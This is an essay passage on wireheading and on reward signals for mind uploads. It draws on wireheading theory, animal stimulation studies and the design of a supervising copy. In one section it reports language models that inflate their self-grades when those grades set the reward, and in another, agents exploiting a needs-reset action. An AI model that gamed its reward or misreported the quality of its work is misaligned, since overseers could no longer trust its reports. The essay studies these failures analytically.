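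The last case, a raised baseline mood, is easiest to judge with the prediction error from the previous section, δ = r − V. Suppose, as a simplification, that a better mood adds 2 to every reward. At first everything turns out 2 better than expected. Once the upload has learned to expect this, the error is (r + 2) − (V + 2), which equals r − V. The upload then learns the same things from good and bad results as it did before, and no act has become a shortcut to reward, so this is not wireheading. One participant in an online debate about whether wireheading is bad described a person like this, who is generally delighted with life but still reacts to events across the normal range. The raised mood would become constant bliss if the engineers raised the baseline so far that bad news no longer registered.

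### Which minds would wirehead

Whether a mind that could wirehead would do so depends on how it compares its options. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), tested several kinds of agent, on paper, with an imaginary device called the delusion box. All the agent's observations of the world pass through the box, which at first leaves them unchanged. With each action, the agent can also send the box a program that alters them.

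A reinforcement learner finds its reward, a number from 0 to 1, among its observations, so it can program the box to show it a reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau work out when it would. Let *P* be the agent's confidence that its world contains such a box, and let *m* be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *Pm* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. Using the box is therefore certainly better once

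P > 1 / (2 − m)

An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

A goal-seeking agent also uses the box if its goal is defined by what it observes, because it can then produce those observations itself. An agent that seeks to predict its observations uses it too, because it can make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids the box, because it would learn little from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner to a drug user, except that it can still reason and learn about the world. They also argue that if the world can damage the reinforcement learner's code, it will, under reasonable conditions, behave like an agent whose only aim is to survive. A wireheading upload of this kind would presumably do just enough work to pay for its hardware, rather than starve like Niven's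 characters.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, proposes avoiding wireheading with agents that score each plan by what their model of the world predicts will happen in the world. Suppose the lawyer's worker copy can seize her reward signal. A day of honest checking brings 6 units of reward, and she also values the checked contracts at 6. Seizing the signal brings 10 units but leaves the contracts unchecked. She would seize the signal if she scored plans by reward, but would check the contracts if she scored plans by their predicted effect on the contracts.

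| Choice | Score by reward received | Score by present values |
|---|---|---|
| Check the contracts | 6 | 6 |
| Seize the signal | 10 | 0 |

The upload will seize the reward signal if she chooses according to how much reward she will receive. But if she chooses according to her present values, she will check the contracts, even if she knows that seizing the signal would leave her perfectly content, because those values give no weight to the contentment of a later self who no longer cares about contracts.

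Hibbard says this is why he does not become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model of the world that the drug would stop him valuing his health and his wife, both of which he values now. The method relies on the model being accurate. He gives the example of a man with a bad model, who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. An upload that sincerely expected to try the signal once and then go back to work might be making the same kind of mistake.

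Everitt and Hutter turned Hibbard's argument into a theorem. They divide the state of the world into the tampering function *d* and everything else, which they call the inner state. If an agent's values depend only on the inner state, then the expected value of an action is

V(a) = Σ P(inner state | a) × u(inner state)

Because *d* does not appear on the right-hand side, tampering with the sensors cannot raise a plan's score, so the agent has no reason to do it.

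Everitt and Hutter's counterexample is an agent that values states of the world, as Hibbard recommends, but values the ones in which its sensor reads 1. This is possible because an agent's sensors are part of the world. The agent scores plans with a model, by its present values, and still wireheads at once. So an agent is safe from wireheading only if the things it values do not include its own reward signal. They add that if tampering could make only a small difference to what the agent values, its reason to tamper is correspondingly small.

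A mind that is still learning what it values can also mislead itself about those values. In another of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess agent is two-thirds sure that it should avoid losing and one-third sure that it should lose, and it treats reward as evidence about which is right. If it loses while forcing its sensor to read 1, it will conclude that losing was the aim, so it gives this plan a score of 1, against 0 for a neutral result. Their remedy is to allow only actions that, on average, leave the agent's beliefs about its values unchanged. Losing then scores (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral result. An upload that could not decide between law and fiction might make the same mistake by rewarding itself for whichever was easier and then treating its new enthusiasm as evidence of what it values.

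### Which kind of mind an upload is

A faithful upload would have the same kind of mind as its original, and people don't fit neatly into either column of the table. For example, many people say they would refuse an electrode, but some of them become addicted to nicotine.

Tomasik (2014) argues that most minds will not wirehead, either because they are too simple to know how or because they are clever enough to see what they would lose. He models people as having a utility function with several weighted terms. Your own happiness might have a weight of 1, each child's 0.5, a spouse's 0.3 and a best friend's 0.1, with further terms for things such as justice and knowledge. He applies this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you wanted while you did nothing in the real world. In Tomasik's version, the machine makes you believe that you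 and everyone you love are happy. It satisfies only the term for your own happiness, so people choose not to enter it.

The argument is reasonable, but someone who maximizes a sum of this kind would still choose to wirehead if the reward were large enough. If a mother has happiness 5 and counts the happiness of her two children, 6 each, at half weight, her total is 5 + 3 + 3 = 11. If the children would be at 0 without her, a machine that gave her 10 would not tempt her, but one that gave her 12 would. Because her own happiness is one of the terms, she is partly like Everitt and Hutter's counterexample. An engineer with full access to an upload's reward circuits could presumably offer much more than 12.

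Two of the other protections that Tomasik describes would also be weaker in an upload. He says that people cannot decide to believe something pleasant, because the brain has no wiring that lets deliberate thought rewrite beliefs. In an upload, beliefs are data, and a program might be able to rewrite them. He also says that a reinforcement learner without boredom or diminishing returns may exploit a single source of reward until it dies of exhaustion. Boredom helps prevent this, but it is one of the things the upload was hoping to remove. Tomasik was not confident in his conclusion, and said he had heard of AI systems that did wirehead.

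The online debate about whether wireheading is bad began with someone who could not see why anyone would refuse it. This person had collected all the arguments they could find and thought most of them assumed their conclusions. They suggested that people who claim to value things in the outside world are confusing their feelings about a predicted state of the world with caring about the state itself. If such people got something they had "wanted" and it gave them no reward, they would conclude that they had predicted badly, not that they had valued it for its own sake.

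One participant described a machine built to maximise paper clips that could edit its own model of the world to expect an enormous number of them. The machine rejects the edit because its current model predicts that the edit would produce no new paper clips. This shows that a mind can coherently care about something other than its own expectations, but not that human minds do. Another participant made a distinction that fits people better. Pleasure from an artificial source, such as an artificial good taste, is still real pleasure, but people also enjoy knowledge, skill and influence, which they can seem to have without having them. Others compared wireheading to death, or objected that a person in bliss uses up resources and does nothing for anyone. Someone else admitted that they would probably be content once wireheaded, but still preferred to make art.

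The original doubter could explain most of this away. A father who buys life insurance will never see the money paid out, but he may feel better on the day he signs. A thought experiment from a later online exchange, in 2025, is harder to dismiss. You must press one of two buttons. One makes a rabbit vanish painlessly, the other painfully, and either way you forget the whole thing. Your future feelings are the same in both cases, yet most people would surely choose the painless button. The doubter can reply that the thought of the painful button feels worse now. That is probably true, but the doubter has then conceded the main point, that the choice depends on a present feeling about an outcome and not on a forecast of future reward.

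The 2025 exchange was about whether a mind that learns from reward is bound to be drawn to wireheading. One side held that the human brain is such a mind and that people can still refuse to wirehead. On this view, the brain has a reward function, which responds to what has happened, and a value function, which evaluates plans beforehand and learns to favour whatever has tended to come just before reward. A person who has never taken cocaine has no such history with it, so her value function can reject the plan even though her reward function would respond strongly to the drug. She can understand how cocaine works without getting hooked, but taking it would hook her because her value function would update and she would want it again.

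The same participant considered which pills a mathematician would accept. The mathematician would refuse a pill that gave him a false memory of having proved the Riemann hypothesis. He would also refuse one that gave him an unexplained good feeling, just as he would refuse cocaine. But he might well accept a pill that led him to solve some other important problem and win people's admiration for it. This suggests that curiosity and the wish for admiration drive him, and that he wants real events to satisfy them. If so, an upload offered the bare feeling of a proof might turn it down, at least the first time.

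The other side took the refusal of cocaine as evidence that learning within one lifetime cannot fully explain the attachment to real outcomes. Evolution must have supplied it, because a mind shaped only by its own rewards would be drawn to the rewards themselves. The example was a robot that gets a reward whenever someone presses a button. A stupid robot would be satisfied with videos of the button, a cleverer one would want the real button pressed, and one that was cleverer still would notice the wire behind it. This participant thought it unlikely that anyone could stop the process at the stage where the robot wants the real button pressed. The reply was that videos bring no reward, so the robot would soon lose interest in them, and that it could fully understand the wire and still prefer the button. Cutting into the wall would destroy what the robot cared about and change it into something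 that no longer cared.

In support of the evolutionary view, another participant gave the example of a captured revolutionary who lets himself be tortured to death to keep a secret. He seems to care more about the cause than about anything he will feel. The reply was that his comrades' approval is also a reward and may outweigh the pain. Examples are unlikely to settle this dispute easily, because someone free to add new kinds of reward can explain nearly any choice. One participant doubted that people would keep refusing to wirehead, and found it plausible that they would want to after enough reflection. This participant refused for now mainly because they were unsure of their own values and had more to gain by waiting.

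The two main disputants agreed that wireheading attracts a reward learner, and for an upload this matters more than their disagreement. The one who defended refusal thought the danger lay in the first try. An upload would then start in the right-hand column of the table, judging by its present values, and one experience of the signal could move it to the left-hand column. It could be restored from a snapshot taken before the experience, but only if it still wanted that or someone else had the authority to do it.

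Hibbard's defence assumes that a person who judges an action to be bad will not do it, which may be too hopeful. Armstrong remarked in an online discussion that addicts do not always want the drug, and that his own much milder addiction to the news had led him to do things that he knew, before, during and after, he did not want to do. This happened even though his values had not changed and his model of the world was accurate. The lawyer who means to start in the morning and starts at four in the afternoon has the same problem, which is why she wanted a reward signal. People in her position sometimes take precautions, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, while he is still sober enough to want to stop.

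## Whether an upload could reward itself into working

An upload could try to do without a judge by keeping control of its own reward signal. The case for this arrangement, self-held reward, has four premises:

1. The upload can trigger its own reward signal.
2. Reward that follows work makes the upload more inclined to work.
3. The upload will trigger the signal only after it has worked.
4. The reward strengthens the inclination to work, and not just the inclination to trigger the signal.

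If all four are true, the upload needs no second copy and no extra hardware to run one.

### Access and reinforcement

It is reasonable to assume that the upload could have access to its own reward signal. Anyone who proposes a judge already assumes that software can drive the upload's reward circuits, and the upload could control that software instead of the judge.

The stimulation experiments support the claim that reward reinforces what it follows, at least for simple acts and prompt rewards. *Learned Industriousness*, a paper on why some people work harder than others of equal ability, argues that when effort repeatedly leads to reward, the sensation of effort becomes somewhat rewarding itself. Someone who has earned rewards by working hard at one task should then work harder at others. If uploads learn in the same way, enough rewarded mornings of checking contracts would make effort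 less unpleasant for the lawyer, and she might find it easier to start a novel too. But she would first have to get through those mornings, earning the reward each time.

### Why the upload would not wait

The psychologist B. F. Skinner observed in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) that a person who rewards himself for working may at any moment "drop the work in hand and obtain the reinforcement". An account of self-reward therefore has to explain why he doesn't.

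Suppose a burst of reward is worth 10 to the lawyer's upload, and the effort and boredom of an hour's work are worth −4. She ends up with 6 if she works before triggering the reward, and 10 if she triggers it at once. Making the reward ten times stronger raises these totals to 96 and 100, so she still gains 4 by skipping the work.

The finished work may also be worth something to her, because clients pay for it. Call this value *w*, the reward *R* and the burden of doing the work *c*. Working and taking the reward gives her *w* + *R* − *c*, while taking the reward without working gives her *R*. If she simply adds up these values, she does better by working only when *w* is greater than *c*, and she would then have worked without the reward, so controlling her own reward doesn't change whether she works.

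Most people are also impatient. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has spent much of his career on this, and Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, says that experiments on people and animals show delayed reward losing its effectiveness in proportion to the delay. A common formula for this is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. The value drops steeply over the first part of the delay and slowly after that. As a result, a small reward can overtake a larger, later one when it gets close, even though the larger one looked better from a distance.

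Suppose that *k* is 1 with delays in hours, that the finished work is worth 6, and that the lawyer is due to start at nine. To keep things simple, she pays the whole cost of the work at nine and receives its value, and any reward for it, at ten. These are her options as they look at midnight and again at nine:

| Option | Value at midnight | Value at nine |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Work, with no reward signal | 0.15 | −1 |
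| Work, then take the reward | 1.05 | 4 |
| Take the reward at nine and do no work | 1 | 10 |

With no reward signal she is an ordinary procrastinator. At midnight she intends to start work at nine, but at nine she would rather not. If she could get the reward only by working, she would start, because working would be worth 4 to her and not working would be worth 0. But when she controls the signal, she can also take the reward without working, and at nine she prefers that to every other option. Planning to take the reward first and work afterwards would not help, because once she had taken it, working would be worth −1 again.

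Impatience also makes a stronger reward more tempting to take without working. At nine, taking the reward is worth *R*/2 + 1 more to the upload than working for it, which is 6 for a reward of 10 and 11 for a reward of 20.

The curve may not measure impatience. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, a 2025 paper, shows that an agent that only wants the most reward per unit of time will produce a curve of the same shape. If it spends time *t* on a pursuit that yields reward *r*, and time *T* on other things that yield nothing, the pursuit is worth *r*/(1 + *t*/*T*) to it. People may therefore discount the future this way partly because time is scarce. That would not help the lawyer, because triggering the signal takes perhaps a second, and a reward of 10 in a second is a far better rate than 6 in an hour.

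People who reward themselves with sweets can have the same trouble. In an online discussion of akrasia, one participant suggested keeping a jar of small chocolate chips on the desk and eating one after each bit of research. Someone else had tried this kind of reward and found it too tempting just to eat the sweets. This is one person's experience, but the temptation would probably be greater for an upload, because chocolate runs out and people get sick of it.

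Animals sometimes work for a reward they could have for free. In *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food*, Neuringer (1969) reports that pigeons pecked a disk to get grain while identical grain was freely available, and that rats pressed a lever for pellets with free pellets beside them. Neuringer concluded that producing food can itself be rewarding. The lawyer may also get some satisfaction from checking a contract well. But pecking takes a pigeon very little effort, and the experiment did not require the animals to leave the free food alone until they had worked.

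### Which act the reward strengthens

Suppose the lawyer does wait. She works for an hour, decides that she has done enough, and triggers the signal. Reinforcement favours recent acts, so it strengthens triggering the signal more than the work that came before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that triggering the signal gets a credit of 1 and that credit halves with each ten-minute stretch of work further back. The last ten minutes of work then get 1/2, and the first ten, which are where a procrastinator most needs help, get 1/64.

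A judge would not remove this problem, since the reward might still reinforce handing in contracts more than checking them. But a worker would still need a contract to hand in, whereas an upload that controls its own reward signal can trigger it without producing one.

In a dissertation on self-reward, Riggs trained sixteen pigeons to peck a key before approaching a food hopper. Eight had to peck once and eight had to peck five times. Riggs then measured how long they kept pecking, with free food and with no food. A habit usually lasts longer if the animal had to respond several times for each reward, so if the food had reinforced the pecking, the birds trained to peck five times should have kept going longer. They did not, and Riggs took this to mean that a reward an animal gives itself does not reinforce the behavior that came before it.

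The evidence is rather indirect. With only eight birds in each group, Riggs could easily have missed a difference. The habit also lasted longer when there was free food, which suggests that eating helped sustain it. An upload might also do better than a pigeon because it knows what the reward is for. A reward that an upload controls might therefore strengthen work to some extent, if the upload could be relied on to wait.

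### Language models that grade themselves

The closest experiments to self-held reward come from machine learning. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, begin by proving when an agent does better to manipulate its reward than to work. Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on what it observes, and not directly on the true state of the world. They make two assumptions:

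- One action, which is always available, brings a reward of 1 whatever state the world is in.
- Actions that pursue the task bring at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1.

The agent discounts rewards by a factor γ for each step it has to wait, with γ at least 0 and less than 1. If it manipulates its reward at every step, it gets 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ) and is the most that any agent could get. If it works for one step and then does whatever is best, it gets at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The first total is larger by at least

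1 − r

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, the agent gives up at least 0.4 with each step of work, however patient it is. The proof doesn't assume that work is tiring. The lawyer is tempted because checking contracts bores her, but this agent would manipulate its reward just because honest work sometimes earns less than the maximum.

Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to say whether a film review was positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise a news article in one sentence. An external measure scored every answer. For summaries it was ROUGE, which counts how much of the wording matches a reference summary. Training ran for 500 rounds, with a reward after each answer, under three arrangements:

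- The external score was the reward, and the model gave no grade.
- The model graded its own answer, but the external score was still the reward.
- The model graded its own answer, and that grade was the reward.

When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When the external score set the reward, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. With self-grades as the reward, inflation was about 0.92 for summaries but about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can inflate its reward and still do some of the work.

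The models also overrated their summaries when their grades had no effect on the reward. Inflation was then about 0.55 on summaries, but close to zero or negative on arithmetic and film reviews. On these figures, control over the reward added about 0.37 to the inflation on summaries. Some of the other 0.55 may be accurate grading rather than overconfidence, because a good summary gets a low ROUGE score if its wording differs from the reference summary.

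The proof covers only agents that choose according to the reward they will receive. An upload who chose according to her present values might refuse to manipulate the signal, at least the first time. But the models in the experiment didn't have to foresee anything, since training reinforced high grades whenever the models happened to produce them. An upload's learning could change her in the same way each time she assessed her work generously, without her ever deciding to cheat. This would probably happen most easily in work like writing, where it is hard to say exactly how good a page is.

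### Agents with a capped reward

Self-held reward might be less dangerous if the upload could have only a limited amount, say 10 units a day. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a capped reward on agents that learned to solve puzzles on a grid. In the main puzzle, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Solving it earned a reward of up to 1, with more for a quicker solution.

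The agent also had three needs, which were to see something new, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need started at 0.5 and could grow with time. The agent's total discomfort, *D*, was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 0.75. At each step the agent received a reward equal to the fall in *D*. Over a whole attempt of *T* steps, the terms in between cancel out:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₍T−1₎ − D₍T₎) = D₀ − D₍T₎ ≤ 0.75

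An agent could therefore never get more than 0.75 from relieving its needs. Metoyer gave some of the agents an extra action, a reset, that set all three needs to zero. These agents could still earn more by also solving the puzzle. On each of the 200 layouts of the main puzzle that Metoyer checked, an agent could have earned at least 1.46 by using the reset once or twice and reaching the goal.

With the reset available, agents learned to solve the main puzzle in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They learned to solve another puzzle in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on the main puzzle, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum reward from relieving their needs, but less than half the total they could have earned by also solving the puzzle.

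The signal helped agents solve the main puzzle when they had to earn it, but hindered them when they could supply it to themselves. Under one setting of the learning algorithm, agents solved the puzzle in 11 of 20 runs when solving it was their only source of reward. Adding the needs without the reset raised this to 20 of 20, while adding both lowered it to 1 of 20.

Metoyer then charged the agents for each reset:

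| Cost per reset | Runs solved, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 |

Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would not be enough. With that penalty, agents in seven of the runs still used the reset at least once per attempt on average, but they solved the puzzle anyway.

Metoyer makes no claim about evolved rewards. These agents' behaviour stayed close to random, unlike an addict's, and in some settings they used the reset less often than chance would predict. Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that an agent acting at random already uses the reset often enough to stay comfortable, so it has little left to learn from the reward. Most of the agents that failed had never learned the task, even if they had reached the goal by luck. The lawyer already knows how to check contracts, so the result is more relevant to an upload trying to acquire a new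 habit than to one that might lose an old one.

It would also be harder to find the right penalty for an upload. Metoyer's agents received a separate reward for solving the puzzle, which was enough to guide them once resets were heavily penalized. The lawyer procrastinates because the value of the finished work is not enough to get her started. If every burst of reward carries a penalty of *p*, she chooses between 10 − 4 − *p* and 10 − *p*, and the difference is still 4. The penalty has to apply only to rewards she has not earned, so something has to be able to identify them.

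### Rules, locks and delays

The lawyer could make it a rule never to reward herself before she has worked. Ainslie thinks people control their impatience mainly through a kind of bargaining with their future selves, using their present choices to predict their later ones. If the lawyer believes that taking the reward early today means she will take it early every day, she has much more to lose than an hour's work.

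Some people keep rules like this, but the lawyer would not, given the numbers in the earlier table. At nine, she values keeping the rule tomorrow only about 0.06 more than breaking it tomorrow, and later days add even less, while breaking it today gains her 6. A more patient upload could keep the rule, but it would also be less likely to need one.

Rules are also easy to bend. The lawyer might decide that fifty minutes is close enough to an hour, or that reading her email counts as work. The person who could not resist the sweets had heard that it might help to write down beforehand exactly what would earn one, but had not tried it. A written list would make excuses harder, but the lawyer would still interpret it herself.

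At midnight, when she still intends to work, she could lock the reward signal until five the next afternoon, which would remove the temptation at nine. But if the lock opens at five whether or not she has worked, the reward gives her no reason to work in the meantime. The lock would also have to withstand a software mind that badly wanted to open it.

A delay between asking for the reward and getting it would weaken the temptation without removing the lawyer's control. With a one-hour delay, the gap at nine between asking for the reward immediately and working first falls from 6 to about 2.7. Longer delays bring the gap closer to 1 but never below 1, which is the reluctance to work she had before there was any reward signal. Delay also weakens reinforcement, so a delay long enough to make the signal safe would probably make it useless.

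### Automatic triggers

Goldiamond (1976) argues in *Self-reinforcement* that reinforcement presupposes an independent decision about whether the subject has met the requirement for a reward. A machine decides in a laboratory, and a teacher decides in a school examination. Many patients learning self-control also have someone or something else to decide for them. Goldiamond objects to the idea of self-reinforcement because it leaves this decision to the subject.

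At midnight, the lawyer could write a test for the next day's work and give a simple program sole control of her reward signal, with instructions to release the reward when the work passes. At nine she could no longer take the reward without working, so her best option would be to work, which is worth 4. The program would need very little hardware, and nobody would have to supervise her.

This should work well when a program can count the output or check it completely. If the upload is copying old records into a database, the program can compare her entries with a second person's. If she is writing proofs in a formal language, a proof checker can verify every step. Checking contracts is harder to test, but the program could plant mistakes in some of them and release the reward only if she finds them all.

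A reward program works badly when it has to count one thing as a substitute for another. The participant who recommended chocolate chips wanted to reward someone for looking up interesting questions. Another participant replied that they had to train themselves not to do this, because otherwise they got no work done. A program that rewards a novelist for every thousand words will also reward a thousand words of padding. She may not mean to cheat, but reinforcement will favour whatever passes the test most easily. She could add rules against repeated sentences and spelling mistakes, but a dull page can still pass.

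Research is also difficult because the researcher has to write the test before she knows what she will find. If she discovers that her experiment is based on a mistake, she should abandon it, but a program that rewards completed experiments will reward her for carrying on. Similarly, a novelist's best work of the month might be deleting a bad chapter. To reward her for that, someone has to read what she deleted and understand what she was trying to write. A program that could do this would itself be a judge. A copy of the novelist would already know what she was trying to do.

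## How a supervising copy would be designed

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) and *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describe ways for copies to monitor and audit each other, which the design of a supervising copy can borrow. Participants in the online thread about wasted time, started by a user called Armok, briefly sketched a supervisor. Experiments on brain stimulation can inform the timing and size of the reward. Design choices below without a source are untested inferences, and all the payoffs are invented.

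### Why use a copy

Unlike a program, a hired editor could tell whether a page is dull, but she would know much less about the novelist than a copy would. If the novelist says she spent the morning on research, the editor has to decide whether to believe her, whereas the copy remembers using research as an excuse and what she usually did instead.

The editor also has aims of her own. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people today can delegate only to other people, whose goals often differ from theirs. A fresh copy of the lawyer, however, wants the same novel finished. Shulman notes that copies made from a saved version start with its motives and loyalties, which someone could examine through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation software. The lawyer could therefore test one copy as a judge, perhaps by giving it badly checked contracts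 with a plausible excuse. If it refused the reward, she could start later judges from the same snapshot, whereas an employer who tests an editor cannot hire her again in exactly the same state of mind.

Hanson expects copies of one person to trust each other more than relatives or identical twins do now. But he also expects them to favour each other so much that they would need strong policies against it. An editor would have less reason to be lenient, and may also know things that neither copy knows. If the lawyer has never understood a certain kind of tax clause, her judge and her worker will miss the same mistakes in it. She might do best with a copy as her regular judge and an occasional check by a tax specialist.

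### When work pays

Let *R* be what the reward is worth to the worker when she decides whether to work, and let *c* be what the work costs her. The judge approves with probability *p* if she has worked and *q* if she has idled. On average, working is worth *pR* − *c* to her and idling is worth *qR*. Working pays when *pR* − *c* is greater than *qR*, or

(p − q)R > c

With a reward of 10, a cost of 4 and a 0.9 chance of approval after work, the result depends on how often the judge approves idling:

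| Chance of approval after idling | Value of working | Value of idling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 6 |

In the last row, the worker does better by idling, even though the judge approves good work nine times in ten. A reward above 13.3 would make working the better choice again. But if the judge approves idling as often as it approves work, no reward is large enough. This is the case when the upload controls her own reward, because she can approve herself whether or not she has worked, so *p* and *q* are both 1.

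A judge that knows the worker's excuses lowers *q*. If it also understands her aims, it will approve a morning spent deleting a bad chapter, which raises *p*. The copies can also lower *c*. *Valuation of opportunity costs by rats working for rewarding electrical brain stimulation* divides the cost of holding down a lever into the exertion and the time the rat gives up. Much of the lawyer's cost may likewise be the time she could spend reading the encyclopedia. If blocking the encyclopedia during working hours cut her cost from 4 to 2, working would be worth 7, and even the judge in the last row would be good enough.

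Rats seem to weigh the chance of a reward in roughly the way the formula assumes. Breton, Conover and Shizgal (2014), in *The effect of probability discounting on reward seeking*, had rats hold down a lever for a set total time to earn a burst of current in the medial forebrain bundle. The current was certain on some trials and had a probability of 0.75 or 0.5 on others. They estimated how long the required hold could be before a rat spent only half its time working for the strongest reward. That time was shorter than for a certain reward by a median factor of 1.47 when the probability was 0.75 and 2.05 when it was 0.5. If the rats had multiplied the reward by its probability, the factors would have been 1.33 and 2.

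The match is good, though the rats varied a lot and only two of the ten completed every phase. The experiment never rewarded a rat for leaving the lever alone, so it supports the *pR* in the formula but doesn't test the *qR*. Three rats at first had a single lever, with a steady or flashing light to show whether the reward was certain. They behaved the same under both lights, and the experimenters then gave them separate levers. An upload could read the rules, but she may also need some experience of losing a reward before the rules affect what she does.

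The formula makes work look like a matter of all or nothing. Niyogi, Shizgal and Dayan (2014), in *Some Work and Some Play*, point out that people and other animals usually divide their time between work and leisure. *Valuation of opportunity costs* uses a rule for the division which, without its upper and lower limits, is

T = Uᵃ / (Uᵃ + Lᵃ)

Here *T* is the share of time spent working, *U* is the payoff from work, *L* is the payoff from everything else, and *a* measures how sensitive the animal is to the difference. The rats' payoffs are reward divided by cost, while the lawyer's are reward minus cost, so applying the rule to her is only a rough illustration. If *a* is 2, she works about 86 per cent of the time when working is worth 5 and idling is worth 2. If idling is worth 6 instead, she still works about 41 per cent of the time. She would still check some contracts, so a bad judge might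 go unnoticed for a while.

*Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* reports a similar pattern when light directly stimulates dopamine neurons. Animals spent less of their time working for the stimulation as it became weaker or required more work. Small changes in the reward should therefore gradually change an upload's working day, which would help the judge adjust it.

### Access to the reward signal

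The worker and the judge must both be unable to write to their own reward circuits. A judge that could reward itself would have little reason to read contracts. The worker should not control the judge's reward either, because the two could then agree to reward each other. Only a third program, running outside both minds, can therefore write to the worker's circuits. The judge sends this program a number from 0 to 10, and the program stimulates the worker by that amount.

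Shulman proposed similar restrictions for copies that inspect each other's countries under a treaty. Inspectors from both sides would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering, and their messages would be public and too short to hide a coded message. A number from 0 to 10 is also short enough, and both copies could read a log of every number the judge sent.

The restrictions also have to cover moving and copying, because a worker who could move herself to a rented machine would escape the lock. She would have to give up both abilities while the arrangement lasts. If either copy alone held the password to the third program, the separation would depend on that copy's self-control. The two could instead split the password with an outsider, such as the company that runs the hardware, so that any change requires all three.

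### What the judge assesses

Hours are the easiest to assess because software can record them. A participant in Armok's thread suggested automatically returning an upload to an earlier backup whenever it spent a whole hour on activities it had listed as procrastination, but recognized that the upload could still idle for fifty minutes of every hour. A judge could set a stricter limit, but the upload could still keep a contract on the screen for an hour without checking it.

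The client pays for finished output, which is a good measure when the judge can check it quickly. It is a worse measure for research, where careful work often fails. Suppose that honest research produces a publishable result half the time and idling produces a convincing imitation 5 per cent of the time. With a reward of 10, (*p* − *q*)*R* is 4.5, barely above the 4 needed to make honest work worthwhile. If the judge instead assesses effort, and approves 90 per cent of honest attempts but also 30 per cent of pretended ones, (*p* − *q*)*R* rises to 6. Judging effort catches fewer idlers in this example, but it gives the researcher a stronger reason to work because her reward depends less on luck.

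The judge could assess effort by reading the worker's mental state from the emulation. Hanson suggests that uploads could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity. This would presumably work best between recent copies, whose brains are almost identical. The judge might then be able to tell whether the worker spent ten silent minutes thinking about a difficult clause or about lunch. But rewarding a mental state teaches the worker to produce that state, so a worker rewarded for the feeling of concentration might learn to produce the feeling without drafting many contracts. It would be safer to use mind-reading only for doubtful cases, such as a day with no visible output.

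Another of Hanson's ideas would make this less intrusive. Two short-lived copies go into a closed environment, which he calls a safe, and only a yes or no comes out. He suggests that one upload could use a safe to show another that they would agree if they had the same information. The worker and judge could each send in a copy. The worker's copy would explain the day, with access to all the worker's private thoughts, and the judge's copy would answer whether the day had been well spent.

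### When the reward comes

In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice received five seconds of stimulation immediately after pressing a lever, and they quickly learned to press it. When the experimenters swapped the active and inactive levers for three of the mice, those mice changed their preference. A prompt reward can therefore teach one act and later a different one, which would be useful if the lawyer moved from contracts to wills.

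Delaying a reward makes learning harder. In both *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* and *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, normal rats learned to press a lever more slowly when the reward came late. One of the delays in the second experiment was only 20 seconds. The rats still learned which lever brought the reward.

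In the first of those experiments, rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens learned as well as normal rats from immediate rewards, but worse from delayed ones. An upload whose emulation got this region slightly wrong might have the same problem. Its makers could test the reward signal with immediate rewards, see it work, and discover only later that the upload learned little from a judge's delayed verdicts.

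Waiting also makes the reward less attractive to a worker who is deciding whether to start. On the discount curve from the previous section, with *k* = 1 and delays in hours, a reward worth 20 immediately is worth 10 after an hour's work. With the better judge, who approves idling only 20 per cent of the time, (*p* − *q*)*R* is 7. If the verdict takes another hour, this falls to about 4.7, still just above her cost of 4. If the verdict takes two more hours, it falls to 3.5 and she idles.

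Some faults show up only after months, for instance when a client sues over a clause the lawyer missed. The judge could therefore release part of the reward after a first reading and the rest once the contract has held up. The first part has to be large enough to get the lawyer to work, because the rest is too distant to motivate her much. She works at a reward of 6, where (*p* − *q*)*R* is 4.2, but not at 5, where it is 3.5.

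If the first verdict proves wrong, the judge cannot undo what the worker has already learned from the reward. It could withhold a reward when the fault is found, but this would mostly discourage whatever she had just been doing, which might be good work. It would be better to give her the old contract again, let her find the missed clause, and reward her for finding it. The judge would then look for that kind of clause in its first readings, so that later rewards depended on whether she had checked it.

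### Size and ceiling

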